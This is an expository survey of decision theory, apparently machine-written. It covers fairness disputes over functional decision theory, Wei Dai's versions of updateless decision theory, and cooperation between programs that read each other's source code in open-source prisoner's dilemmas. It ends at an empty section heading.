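Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have not made the notion of a "fair" problem precise. Suppose a game punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of Fiona, their name for an agent that follows FDT. The payoffs depend only on actions, but Fiona always loses, while Carl, who follows causal decision theory, might win. Intuitively, Carl's version of the game should use a copy of Carl instead, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not know a general and principled way to translate a problem that is unfair to one theory into an equivalent problem for another.

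An agent's workings can affect its payoff even when nobody inspects them. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) mentions an agent that might overheat when some actions require more computation than others. Two programs could choose the same action after calculations of different lengths, and only the longer calculation might damage the machine. Soares and Fallenstein doubt that causal decision theory can easily handle this, because its models usually represent the action as a single node in a causal diagram and leave out the transistors that produce the heat.

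### Agents that can simulate their predictor

Computing time can also determine what a predictor can find out. Gary Drescher, who worked on decision theory on LessWrong and a related mailing list, devised "agent simulates predictor", a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor can reason about the agent's program but has too little computing power to run it to the end. The agent has enough power to run the predictor's program in full.

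1. The agent runs the predictor's program and finds out whether the second box contains $1,000,000.
2. The agent now regards the contents as settled. Whatever they are, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, so the agent takes both.
3. The predictor cannot run the agent, but it can prove from the agent's program that the agent will reason in this way.
4. The predictor leaves the second box empty, and the agent receives $1,000.

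A similar agent that lacks the computing power to run the predictor cannot find out what is in the box. If it reasons that its choice and the prediction will match, it takes one box. A predictor that can prove the agent will do this fills the box, and the agent receives $1,000,000. The stronger agent receives $999,000 less because of its additional computing power.

The problem is awkward for updateless decision theory (UDT), Wei Dai's family of theories in which an agent weighs the consequences of its own program's behaviour. Once a UDT agent simulates the predictor and learns what it will do, the agent stops treating the prediction as depending on its own computation. The agent might even prove that using any proof above a certain length will leave it with only $1,000, but early versions of UDT gave it no way to respond by ignoring the long proof it had found.

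In *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, Wei Dai reprints two further variants that he sent to the mailing list on 12 April 2010. He was responding to Vladimir Nesov, who wanted to treat an agent's environment, including any predictor, as a function of the agent's strategy rather than its source code. Dai doubted that this was possible in general.

In one variant, Omega simulates the agent for 10¹⁰⁰ ticks, or steps of computation, and predicts "one box" only if the simulation returns "one box" within that time. The agent has 10²⁰⁰ ticks to make the actual decision. A program that returns "one box" immediately has the same input-output function as one that first counts to 10¹⁵⁰ and then returns "one box", but the quick program receives $1,000,000 and the slow one receives nothing. So the function alone does not determine the payoff. Dai thought that the first version of UDT would do badly here because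 it would take too long to compute its decision.

In the other variant, Omega shows the agent a million boxes and lets it take one. Omega has used 10¹⁰⁰ ticks and every shortcut it could find to predict the choice, and has put $1,000,000 in every box except the one it predicted. The agent has 10¹⁰⁰ + 10⁵⁰ ticks but no copy of the predictor's source code. A program that just returns "box 7" will find that box empty. Another program might reach "box 7" through a calculation that uses all its ticks and has no shortcut. Omega then has to guess, and if it guesses at random, box 7 contains the $1,000,000 with probability 999,999/1,000,000.

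Adding running time to the output, as with the password check, fixes the model for the quick and slow programs but not for the million boxes. A program could wait for almost all of its ticks and then return a stored "box 7". This takes about as long as the unpredictable calculation, but Omega can predict the result by skipping the waiting. The payoff depends on whether Omega can find a shortcut, which depends on both the program's text and Omega's methods. Dai concluded that "many properties of the decision computation might affect the environment" besides its final output.

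Dai had described a related difficulty in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In his version, agent A has 10¹⁰⁰ ticks of computing time and agent B has far more. While working out the consequences of its own options, B is likely to prove what A will do by simulating A, and then defect. Dai called this "unintentional simulation", because B simulates A only as a by-product of searching for proofs.

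### Disputes over fairness and success

If fairness requires payoffs to depend only on choices or policies, both of Dai's variants are unfair, because programs that make the same choice get different payoffs. It is less settled whether agent simulates predictor is fair. One participant in the online debate defined three essentially equivalent classes of fair problems for UDT, one based on single-player games, one on programs with an oracle that solves the halting problem, and one on formulas in provability logic, which is used to reason about what can be proved. Agent simulates predictor does not translate into any of them, and none covers programs without an oracle.

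Another participant argued that the problem looks fair when it is repeated many times. If the predictor knows what happened in all the earlier rounds and can learn from patterns in them, it will eventually learn the agent's policy whatever the source code is, so only the policy matters. This is a good reason to call the repeated game fair, but it doesn't apply to a single game, which has no earlier rounds to learn from.

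Others questioned why anyone should exclude such problems. The "agent simulates predictor" problem was meant to capture part of what happens in real bargaining, and designers need decision theories that work in the situations their agents will face. Defenders of the distinction suspected that a theory that did well on these problems would do badly on others. Their opponents suggested a theory that first identifies the kind of problem and then applies a suitable method. This might help an agent in practice, but those who propose it concede that the agent needs to consider how it computes its answer.

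Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, criticises the standard of success. He asks what it means for a problem to be fair, in the sense that the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour. If the dependence is evidential, evidential decision theory will often do better than FDT. Causal theorists consider what would happen if the agent acted differently, but they deny Newcomb's problem is fair, because the outcome also depends on the contents of a box the agent cannot control. Schwarz concludes that the sense of "fair" in which FDT's followers do best is tailored to FDT, and that nobody has offered an independent criterion.

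He also disputes how Yudkowsky and Soares compare earnings. If both boxes are transparent and the second visibly holds $1,000,000, a follower of causal decision theory takes both and receives $1,001,000, which is $1,000 more than a follower of FDT, who takes only the second. But FDT's followers see a full box more often. In a comment of January 2019, Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He prefers, though, to judge theories by their results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how those problems arose. He admits that he cannot prove this test is better.

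Barnett reports a similar argument from the causal decision theorist James Joyce, who holds that one should assess a choice from the agent's own perspective. If the second box contains a fixed amount N, the agent is choosing between N and N + $1,000. Barnett accepts this as a reply to the argument from earnings but still favours taking only the second box, because the agent also knows that the prediction reliably matches its choice.

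On Schwarz's preferred test, Dai's quick and slow programs face different problems, one with a full box and the other with an empty one, and both fail to take an extra $1,000. Their running time determines which problem they face but not how well they choose. Schwarz also considers an engineer who wants to build an agent that does as well as possible over its lifetime. If the engineer has to install one of the two programs before Omega makes its prediction, the difference in running time is worth $1,000,000.

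## Choosing what a decision procedure selects: an output, a mapping or a program

An engineer who installs either the quick or the slow program before Omega makes its prediction chooses a whole program. An agent that is already running seems to choose something smaller, such as a single action. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) began in 2009 with a choice among single actions, but Dai found problems in which that was not enough. By January 2011, he had replaced it with a choice among input-output mappings and then with a choice among programs.

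### One output at a time

Dai set out the original version, now called UDT 1.0, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). The agent is a program S. Its input X is a string of bits that holds all its memories and observations, and it must return an output Y. The agent represents the world as another program, P, which calls S wherever the agent acts. To choose between two outputs, the agent works out how P would run with each and picks the one whose run it prefers.

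P might also contain a different program that always returns the same output as S for the same input. If S returns Y on X, so does the other program, even though P doesn't call S there. Under UDT 1.0, a choice therefore has consequences wherever something computes the agent's input-output function, however it does so. Dai also allows looser logical relations, such as the one between S and a program that returns only the first bit of S's output.

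An agent can rarely prove what all these consequences are, so Dai assumes that it has a "mathematical intuition" subroutine to estimate how likely they are. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of returning Y on input X as

EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) × U(E).

E is a possible history of how the world programs run, and U(E) is the value the agent places on that history. M(X, Y, E) is the estimated probability of E if the agent returns output Y on input X. The agent returns the Y with the highest sum of M(X, Y, E) × U(E) over all E.

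Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a fair coin. After heads, it asks the agent for $100. After tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts the agent would have paid after heads. Suppose Omega predicts perfectly and the agent, who starts with $100, sees heads. Paying leaves the agent with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050. Refusing leaves it with $100 either way. The theory is "updateless" because its sum still includes the history in which the coin landed tails, so the agent pays even though it knows the coin landed heads.

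A single output is enough here because P only ever depends on what S returns for one input, "heads".

### The problem of the two copies

Dai then devised a problem that depends on two inputs. Omega copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy must choose A or B without communicating with the other. Each receives $10 if they choose different letters and nothing if they choose the same one.

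People easily solve this with the rule "take A if your number is 1 and B if it is 2". But copy 1 under UDT 1.0 never considers such a rule. It only compares returning A with returning B on input 1, which requires estimating what each choice implies about copy 2. Garrabrant observed in *Functional Side Effects* that the reasons for S(1) = A are exactly the reasons for S(2) = A. The problem is also symmetric between A and B, which leaves two consistent estimates.

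| What copy 1 believes | Value of returning A | Value of returning B |
|---|---|---|
| The other copy will return the same letter | $0 | $0 |
| The other copy will return the other letter | $10 | $10 |

Either way, copy 1 is indifferent and has to break the tie, perhaps by taking the earlier letter of the alphabet. Copy 2 runs the same code, so it reaches the same tie and breaks it the same way. Both return A and receive nothing. Two agents that each tossed a coin would do better, because they would choose differently half the time and receive $5 each on average.

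### Choosing the whole mapping

Dai's remedy, UDT 1.1, has the agent compare every mapping from inputs to outputs that it might implement before it considers its input. The problem of the two copies has four such mappings.

| Mapping | Output on 1 | Output on 2 | Each copy receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | A | A | $0 |
| f₂ | B | B | $0 |
| f₃ | A | B | $10 |
| f₄ | B | A | $10 |

McAllister gives the expected utility of a mapping f as

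EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) × U(E),

where M(f, E) is the estimated probability of history E if the agent implements f. If f\* is the mapping with the highest expected utility, an agent that receives input X returns f\*(X).

f₃ and f₄ still tie, but the tie is now harmless because both copies run the same code and so break it the same way. If they settle on f₃, copy 1 returns f₃(1) = A and copy 2 returns f₃(2) = B. The copies' similarity now makes them choose the same rule, rather than the same letter as it did under UDT 1.0.

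The input no longer appears in M, so the agent can find f\* before it receives any input and never has to repeat the calculation. But the search is much larger. With two outputs and 20 possible inputs, a UDT 1.0 agent compares two outputs for the input it has received, while a UDT 1.1 agent compares 2²⁰ mappings, more than a million.

Choosing a mapping solves the problem for copies with the same code and goals. Abram Demski, a decision theorist who mostly regards UDT as the ideal, argues in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) that this does not solve coordination problems between agents in general. People had hoped that a UDT agent could select a policy that gives others a reason to cooperate, or infer that other UDT agents were more likely to cooperate if it did. Demski thinks neither idea works without further conceptual advances, and he connects the failure to UDT's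 difficulties with uncertainty about logical facts.

### What the agent has already read

Garrabrant preferred UDT 1.0. He objected that under UDT 1.1, copy 1 acts as though it had complete control over copy 2's output. Copy 1 has already seen its number, so it can determine only the value of the mapping at 1. Assuming more control is harmless when both copies want the same thing, but in another problem they might want different things.

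A commenter replied that the agent receives its number without looking at it, and could store it in external memory, choose a mapping, and only then read the number and apply the mapping. Both copies choose the same mapping because neither has used the only information that distinguishes them. The commenter thought it was a matter of language whether one copy then "controls" the other.

Garrabrant answered with a case in which reading the number changes what the agent wants. Someone will terminate copy 1 if the letters match and copy 2 if they differ. Garrabrant would choose at random so that his other copy could not take advantage of him. The commenter thought that an agent who expects its preferences to change has even more reason to choose a mapping first, since its future self might work against its present goals. An agent whose program chooses a mapping first needs no separate commitment,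 because it is just running its program.

They eventually agreed that the input is the information that the agent has not yet received or processed. Everything it has processed belongs to its decision procedure and may have changed its probabilities or goals. The commenter added only that it would be more in the spirit of UDT to say that a different agent has replaced the original one. Under this division, the text of S doesn't by itself determine which mappings are available. In Dai's wording, the agent learns its number before it hears what the experiment is. If it has already adapted its goals to that number, there may no longer be a single agent that can choose for both copies.

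Garrabrant's termination case also shows that the formula assumes an agent without self-centred values. U assigns values to histories of the whole world and does not mark either copy as "me", so it cannot represent copy 1's wish to be the survivor. Exactly one copy dies whatever the letters are, so an agent that values both copies equally is indifferent between all four mappings. In a later post, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai acknowledges that UDT avoids the difficulties of self-centred values by assuming that the agent has none, but that people seem to have them.

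A thought experiment in MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) applies the approach of choosing a mapping first to a life-or-death decision. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor simulated the agent long ago and put a bomb in Left only if it predicted that the agent would take Right. It errs once in 10²⁴ predictions. The agent sees the bomb and a note in which the predictor explains that it predicted Right.

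MacAskill argues that functional decision theory (FDT) recommends taking Left, which he considers absurd because an agent that is certain what each option will bring should take the better one. A commenter defended Left by judging the mapping by the odds before the prediction. Agents who would take Right always pay $100, while agents who would take Left burn once in 10²⁴ cases. On that calculation, Left is better unless avoiding the fire is worth more than $10²⁶.

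Another commenter pointed out that the case is ambiguous, because MacAskill does not specify what the simulated agent sees. If the simulated agent sees an empty Left box, the agent can adopt the mapping "take Left if it is empty, and Right if it contains a bomb". The predictor will then almost always leave Left empty, and an agent that finds a bomb there can still avoid it. The two ways of evaluating a choice conflict only if the simulated agent also sees a bomb.

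### Choosing a program and a time

UDT 1.1 still has trouble in Dai's prisoner's dilemma between a slow agent, A, and a fast agent, B, which unintentionally simulates A. With the payoffs from Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the game, each agent receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the other receives nothing.

Once B has proved what A will do, it treats A's move as settled and defects, because defecting pays $1,000 more whichever move A makes. If A can foresee this, it will defect too, since cooperating would leave it with nothing. Both end up with $1,000, when they would have received $1,000,000 if B had lacked the extra computing power.

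Dai's solution, first posted on 25 January 2011 and reprinted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, is for A to turn itself into a new program, K. K simulates the original A and B, cooperates if both turn themselves into K within a time limit, and defects otherwise. If B finds a proof that A becomes K, it can then compare its own options.

| What B does | What A, now running K, does | B receives |
|---|---|---|
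| becomes K within the limit | cooperates | $1,000,000 |
| does not become K in time, and defects | defects | $1,000 |
| does not become K in time, and cooperates | defects | $0 |

B does best by becoming K before the limit, so simulating A no longer leads B to defect. Becoming K is also safe for A if A has enough ticks left to run the check. If B stays as it is, K defects, and A receives at least the $1,000 it would have earned by defecting outright.

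This solution becomes available if UDT is changed so that the agent chooses among programs it could become and takes into account how long it spends choosing. Becoming K just after the limit costs B $999,000 even if B's reasoning is otherwise the same. Dai called the resulting theory UDT2 but did not formulate it precisely. One idea was to interrupt the mathematical intuition subroutine at regular intervals. At each interruption, the agent would consider, for every possible program T, what would follow if S became T at that moment on input X. It would then run the best T on X. One candidate would let the subroutine continue and repeat the evaluation later.

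Dai thought that UDT2 could also solve the problem of the two copies without a built-in instruction to ignore the input. Let T be the program "return A if the input is 1, otherwise return B". Copy 1 will become T if it thinks that copy 2 is then likely to do the same. Under UDT 1.0, expecting the copies to act alike made every option look worthless, but here it gives each copy a reason to become T, because two copies running T return different letters. In *Functional Side Effects*, Garrabrant made a similar suggestion, in which the agent would look for an output whose side effect is that the other copy returns the other letter, and might end up deciding to run UDT 1.1. Dai replied that this resembled UDT2 and was probably a step in the right direction.

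Nesov immediately objected that UDT2 looks like a special case of UDT 1.0 in which every output has the form "turn into program T at time t". A commenter on Garrabrant's post repeated this objection and added that there should then also be a "UDT2.1", in which the agent chooses a mapping from inputs to outputs of this form.

Formally, Nesov is right. His repair is the same as adding running time to the output of a password check. But an output that contains the text of a program and the time taken to choose it already describes mechanism. UDT 1.0 can handle the slow and fast agents only after someone has noticed that cooperating and defecting are not the only options.

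Dai claimed that UDT2 also handles the case of an agent that simulates its predictor and his own two variants of Newcomb's problem, but he left out the details. When he reposted the proposal, he said he was not very happy with it. In his later post on decision theory's puzzles, he was no longer sure that UDT is on the right track. One reason was that UDT assumes an agent can read its own source code and treat its similarity to other agents as a mathematical problem, which people cannot do.

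### A function shared by several processes

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) separates the question of what an agent selects from the question of what else changes with the selection. It calls a theory updateless if the agent selects its whole decision rule without conditioning on what it has observed. An updateless theory can be evidential, causal or functional. In one of the paper's examples, an agent under updateless evidential decision theory cooperates while an agent under updateless causal decision theory defects, because the two theories disagree about what depends on the selected rule.

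In functional decision theory (FDT), a decision affects everything that depends on the function the agent computes. Yudkowsky and Soares compare two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo. Even if their designs differ, both return 7336 for 6288 + 1048 if they work. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of two such systems "subjunctively depends" on the function they compute. A coincidental similarity doesn't create this dependence. If both calculators happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would not change the colour of the one in Tokyo.

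This matters in a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin, who reasons the same way as the agent. A follower of causal decision theory treats the twin's move as fixed and defects, because defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. The twin reasons likewise, and each receives $1,000. A follower of functional decision theory considers what would happen if the function they both compute returned "cooperate". Both would then cooperate and receive $1,000,000 each, so the agent cooperates.

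Formally, the agent needs a set of beliefs P and a graph G that records which variables depend on which others. With observations x, it chooses the action a that maximises

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

V is the value of the outcome. The operator "do" sets a variable to a chosen value and recalculates everything that depends on it. A causal theorist applies the operator to the agent's physical act, so the twin's move stays as it was. Yudkowsky and Soares apply it to the output of the agent's decision function, and the twin's move also depends on that output.

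As written, the formula selects an action, as UDT 1.0 does, and not a mapping. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they prefer a version in which the agent selects a policy, and that as far as they can tell the difference matters only in problems with several agents. The two copies face a problem of this kind.

Yudkowsky and Soares also consider having the agent ask what would happen if it used a different function. This seems easier than asking what would happen if its own function returned something else for the same input, which is mathematically impossible, but it leads to the same difficulty in Newcomb's problem. The predictor there has modelled the agent's actual function. If the agent imagines using another function while the prediction stays the same, it loses the connection between its choice and the prediction, which FDT is supposed to preserve. To keep that connection,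 it must imagine that the predictor's model of the old function returns what the new one would, which requires the old function to return something it does not.

Soares and Fallenstein had met the same obstacle when they tried to define UDT with probabilities. If an agent's program does not return policy π, the statement that it does has probability zero, so the agent cannot condition on it in the ordinary way. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek notes that FDT's advocates admit they lack a satisfactory theory of such suppositions. He cites Yudkowsky and Soares, as well as Levinstein and Soares's later defence of FDT, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020).

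Schwarz doubts that anyone needs to suppose something mathematically impossible. An agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", which is an ordinary claim that might be true or false. This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't determine which other processes would change along with the agent.

### Which function does a calculator compute?

MacAskill argues that there is often no fact about whether two processes compute the same function. He imagines a foreign calculator that is identical to an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not. For 2 + 3, the ordinary calculator shows 5 and the foreign one shows −5.

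If the foreign minus sign has its usual meaning, the second calculator computes the negative of the sum. But if people in that country use the sign to mark positive numbers, both calculators compute the sum but display it differently. Nothing inside the machines determines which description is right. MacAskill concludes that whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm depends on how someone chooses to interpret the predictor's symbols. An FDT agent should take one box on some interpretations and two on others.

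Whether two programs have the same input-output function depends on the interface, and for a physical process the interface includes an interpretation of its symbols. This may not matter much for the calculators. One reply is that both displays depend on the same sum, whatever the signs mean. If 2 + 2 were 5, the first would show 5 and the second −5. Dai's original theory allowed for related functions as well as identical ones, so an agent can track this dependence without deciding whether the foreign calculator really computes the sum.

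MacAskill expects any account of related algorithms to suffer from the same indeterminacy. Most accounts of physical computation require only some mapping from physical states to computational ones, and many processes can satisfy many such mappings at once. His more troublesome example is that part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm. The agent would then have to suppose that the economy changes with its decision, even though the economy is irrelevant to the choice between boxes. FDT needs a principled restriction on which mappings count, and knowing how to translate a minus sign does not provide one.

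A commenter who defended FDT agreed that a successful account must exclude cases like the economy, and called defining FDT's counterfactuals a big challenge. The commenter thought an agent could treat these counterfactuals as subjective, as Bayesians treat probabilities, but conceded that less indeterminacy is still better.

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), a blog post, adds a case in which whether two people run the same algorithm depends on what one of them chooses. Someone is psychologically identical to the agent until the two play a prisoner's dilemma, and then defects. If the agent also defects, they seem to have run the same algorithm, and running the same algorithm is FDT's reason for cooperating. If the agent cooperates, they have run different algorithms, and FDT gives the agent no reason to cooperate with a defector. The post also questions predictions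 that use an approximate model of the agent. When the predictor's algorithm differs from the agent's, the question of what the predictor's algorithm would return if the agent's returned something else may have no answer.

### FDT as a search over programs

A different formulation of FDT makes these dependencies explicit. It describes the environment as a program, Env, that takes the agent's policy as an argument and returns a utility. The policy is also a program, and the agent should run

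Policy\* = argmax Env(Policy),

the policy for which Env returns the highest value. For Newcomb's problem, Env first calls the policy to obtain Omega's prediction and fills or empties the second box accordingly. It then calls the policy again to obtain the agent's choice. A policy that returns "one box" earns $1,000,000, and a policy that returns "both" earns $1,000. In the twin's dilemma, Env calls the policy once for each player. The prediction or the twin's move changes with the agent's choice because the same program appears in two places, and the agent needs no graph of logical dependencies.

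In this formulation, causal decision theory corresponds to a different environment, in which something overwrites the agent's choice after the second call without affecting the prediction. Suppose a machine runs a one-boxing policy, Omega fills the box, and a cosmic ray then flips a bit so that the machine takes both boxes and receives $1,001,000. If agents could intervene in their own decisions like this, taking both boxes would be correct. The two theories therefore appear to disagree about what kind of environment the agent is in.

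Causal theorists need not accept this description. In a passage that the 2026 post quotes, Schwarz says that considering taking one box just means considering a case in which one's decision function returns "one box", so nothing has to overrule the function.

The formulation also does not answer MacAskill's objection. The calls to the policy are visible once Env is written, but whoever writes Env must decide what to represent as a call. A real predictor may be a psychologist with a notebook, and deciding whether the notebook is a call to the policy or a separate program that usually agrees with it is the original question about shared functions. The search also has practical limits, since there are infinitely many policies and agents that simulate each other may never finish.

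The agent searches over programs here, but in both examples it could just as well search over mappings, because Env uses only what the policy returns. Any two policies with the same input-output function therefore earn the same amount. They can earn different amounts if Env also counts the policy's steps, as in Dai's problem with the quick and slow programs, or passes the policy's source code to another player who reads it before choosing a move.

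## Checking whether other programs can read the source code

A player who reads another player's source code can respond to details that the input-output function leaves out. Game theorists study this in program games, where each person submits a program to play for them, and each program receives the others' source code as input. Suppose two programs play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, where the row player's payoff is listed first.

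| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without access to source code, both players defect and receive 1.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) defines a program equilibrium as a choice of one program per player such that no player can expect a higher payoff by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. The paper builds on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a list of instructions for a machine and a file that other programs can read.

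In such a game, a program's input-output function maps each possible opponent's text to an action. The substitution test here is whether an opponent treats all programs with the same function alike. If it doesn't, the game is not fair. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, calls a strategy intensional if it reacts to features that don't affect an opponent's behaviour, such as a label, a style of writing or a secret keyword.

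### Comparing texts

Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma compares its opponent's text with its own. It cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each receives 3. If only one does, the program defects and the other player receives at most 1, so both players submitting it is a program equilibrium. Later authors call this program CliqueBot. Dai's program K relied on a similar check.

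The same device works in games with more players and actions. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any payoffs the players could reach by choosing their strategies independently, provided each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could hold them to. The programs play the agreed strategies if all the texts match, and punish any player whose text differs.

CliqueBot fails the substitution test. Suppose the second player adds a useless instruction to CliqueBot, but the altered program still compares its opponent's text with the original. It computes the same function as the original, because it cooperates with the original text and defects against every other. When the two play each other, the original defects because the altered text doesn't match, while the altered program cooperates. The second player gets 0 instead of the 3 it would have got with the original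 program.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a more likely accident, in which someone from a different community writes a slightly different CliqueBot. Each version cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so the two defect against each other and both players receive 1.

### Searching for a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that reason about each other's code. One of them searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, using the axioms of Peano arithmetic, a standard formal theory of the whole numbers. It cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. Andrew Critch later named this program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of opponent cooperation". As long as the axioms prove only true statements, DUPOC never cooperates with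 an opponent that defects against it.

Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other cooperates. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) explains this using Löb's theorem, which states that if the axioms prove "if P is provable, then P is true", they also prove P.

1. Let P be the statement that DUPOC cooperates with a copy of itself.
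2. If P is provable, DUPOC's search finds a proof and DUPOC cooperates, so P is true. The axioms can prove this from DUPOC's code.
3. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove P.
4. Each copy therefore finds a proof and cooperates.

Strictly speaking, this DUPOC is not a program, because no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary statement is provable. Critch showed that a version that checks only proofs up to some length, such as a million characters, can still cooperate with itself.

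DUPOC doesn't require identical texts, but with a limit on proof length, its choice still depends on how its opponent is written. If a program halts and cooperates, a complete record of its run proves that it does, but the record may be too long. Suppose a program does a long, scrambled calculation that ignores its input, then cooperates if the result is even, which it is. This program has the same input-output function as one that cooperates immediately. DUPOC can easily cooperate with the simple program, but it will defect against the scrambled one unless a short proof shows that the result is even.

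*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates when they play each other. DUPOC defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Both search for proofs up to the same length. The proof system treats the two actions symmetrically, so swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap also turns one program's search into the other's, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CUPOD would defect even though DUPOC had proved that it cooperates, which is impossible. Both searches therefore fail, and each program takes its default action.

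In this match, CUPOD acts just like a program that always cooperates, but DUPOC cooperates with that program and defects against CUPOD. A record of CUPOD's run would prove that CUPOD cooperates, but the record includes a failed search through every proof up to the length limit, so the record is far longer than the limit.

Cooper and colleagues also note that if the opponent is a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be difficult or impossible.

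### Running the opponent

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that doesn't need to analyse its opponent's source code. With a small probability ε, it cooperates. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program with itself as the other player and copies the resulting action. Oesterheld compares it to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The program is usually called the ε-grounded Fair Bot, shortened here to the grounded bot.

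If ε were zero, two grounded bots would simulate each other forever. If ε is 0.05, each run has a 5% chance of ending the chain, so a chain averages 1/0.05 = 20 nested runs, counting the outermost. Fewer than 1% of chains have more than 100 runs. The innermost run cooperates and all the others copy it, so each player receives 3.

A program that always defects does much worse against the grounded bot. It receives 5 when the bot cooperates outright and 1 when the bot copies it, an average of

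0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.20.

A subtler opponent might defect only some of the time. If it cooperates with probability c, the grounded bot cooperates with probability 0.05 + 0.95c, and the opponent's average payoff is

1.20 + 2.75c − 0.95c².

This rises steadily from 1.20 at c = 0 to 3 at c = 1, so an opponent does best by cooperating every time. With these payoffs, the same holds for any ε up to 1/3. If ε is larger, the bot so often cooperates without checking its opponent that the opponent gains by defecting occasionally. Oesterheld gives a limit of 2/3 for a game in which a lone defector receives 4 instead of 5.

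The grounded bot's action depends only on what the opponent does when it plays the grounded bot. Adding useless instructions to the opponent or scrambling its calculations makes no difference, so the opponent's input-output function is enough to predict how the grounded bot will treat it. This assumes that simulations can take as long as they need. If the opponent never halts, 95% of the time the grounded bot never halts either. A programmer can prevent this by making the bot stop the simulation after a set number of steps and defect, but that bot may cooperate with a quick program and defect against a slow one with the same input-output function.

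The grounded bot's own text can still affect its payoff, because the opponent can read it. CliqueBot defects against the bot, which copies the defection 95% of the time, but DUPOC cooperates. As Oesterheld shows, the axioms prove that if DUPOC cooperates, the grounded bot does too, since it then cooperates whether or not it copies DUPOC. Löb's theorem then applies as it does to two copies of DUPOC.

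DUPOC and the grounded bot both cooperate with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn them 5. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that its opponent would defect against a constant defector. Oesterheld adapts PrudentBot to opponents that make random choices by requiring a proof that they would defect against a constant defector with probability at least θ. The grounded bot does so 95% of the time, so the adapted PrudentBot cooperates with it if θ is 0.95 but defects if θ is 0.96.

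### What simulation can enforce

A simulation shows what the opponent did in one run, and an opponent that makes random choices may act differently in the real game. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a game of trust. The first player has $3 and can keep it or send it to the second player. If the first player sends the money, it doubles to $6, and the second player either keeps everything or returns $4.

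Suppose the first player's program simulates the second player's program once and sends the money only if the simulation returns $4. If the second program keeps everything with probability q, its average payoff is (1 − q)(2 + 4q) dollars. At q = 1/4 this is $2.25, more than the $2 it would get by always returning $4. If the first program runs two independent simulations and requires both to return $4, the average payoff falls to (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which is never more than $2, so the second player has no reason to cheat.

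With three players, the simulations may never end. If each grounded bot simulates both of the others whenever it doesn't cooperate outright, then at ε = 0.05 each run starts 1.9 more on average, and the probability that the process ever ends is only about 5%. Cooper and colleagues propose a solution in which each program first reads a sequence of random numbers and counts how many come before the first one below ε. This count is the program's depth. At depth zero, the program acts immediately. At any other depth, it simulates all the programs, but removes numbers from the start of the sequence it gives them so that their depth is lower than its own, which ensures that the process ends with probability 1.

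If all the programs read the same random sequence, they can achieve almost everything that text comparison can. Cooper and colleagues prove this for any achievable payoffs that give each player strictly more than the others could limit them to. But the proof requires the programs to detect when an opponent uses private random numbers. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can always tell whether a program's output depends on such numbers, so the programs in the proof check whether the opponent reads them. An opponent that reads a private number and ignores it computes the same function as one that never reads it, but only the one that reads it risks punishment. Cooper and colleagues say that simulation-based programs respond in the same way to any two programs that behave identically, but the programs in this proof do not always do so.

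Without a shared sequence, simulation can achieve less. In another of their examples, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and receive 10 each if all cooperate. Pirates who defect take 14 each, though at most two can do so, and the rest receive nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, the lawyers enforce an equal split that leaves everyone with 9.

Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4. The other two simulate it separately, and each hires a lawyer if the simulation defects. The simulations use different random numbers, so both pirates hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time, and the first pirate receives 10.75 on average. Punishing by defecting instead doesn't work either, because the first pirate still averages about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, no programs in a broad class based on simulation can keep all three pirates cooperating. Programs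 that compare each other's text can, because they detect any change with certainty, even a harmless one.

### People and language models as programmers

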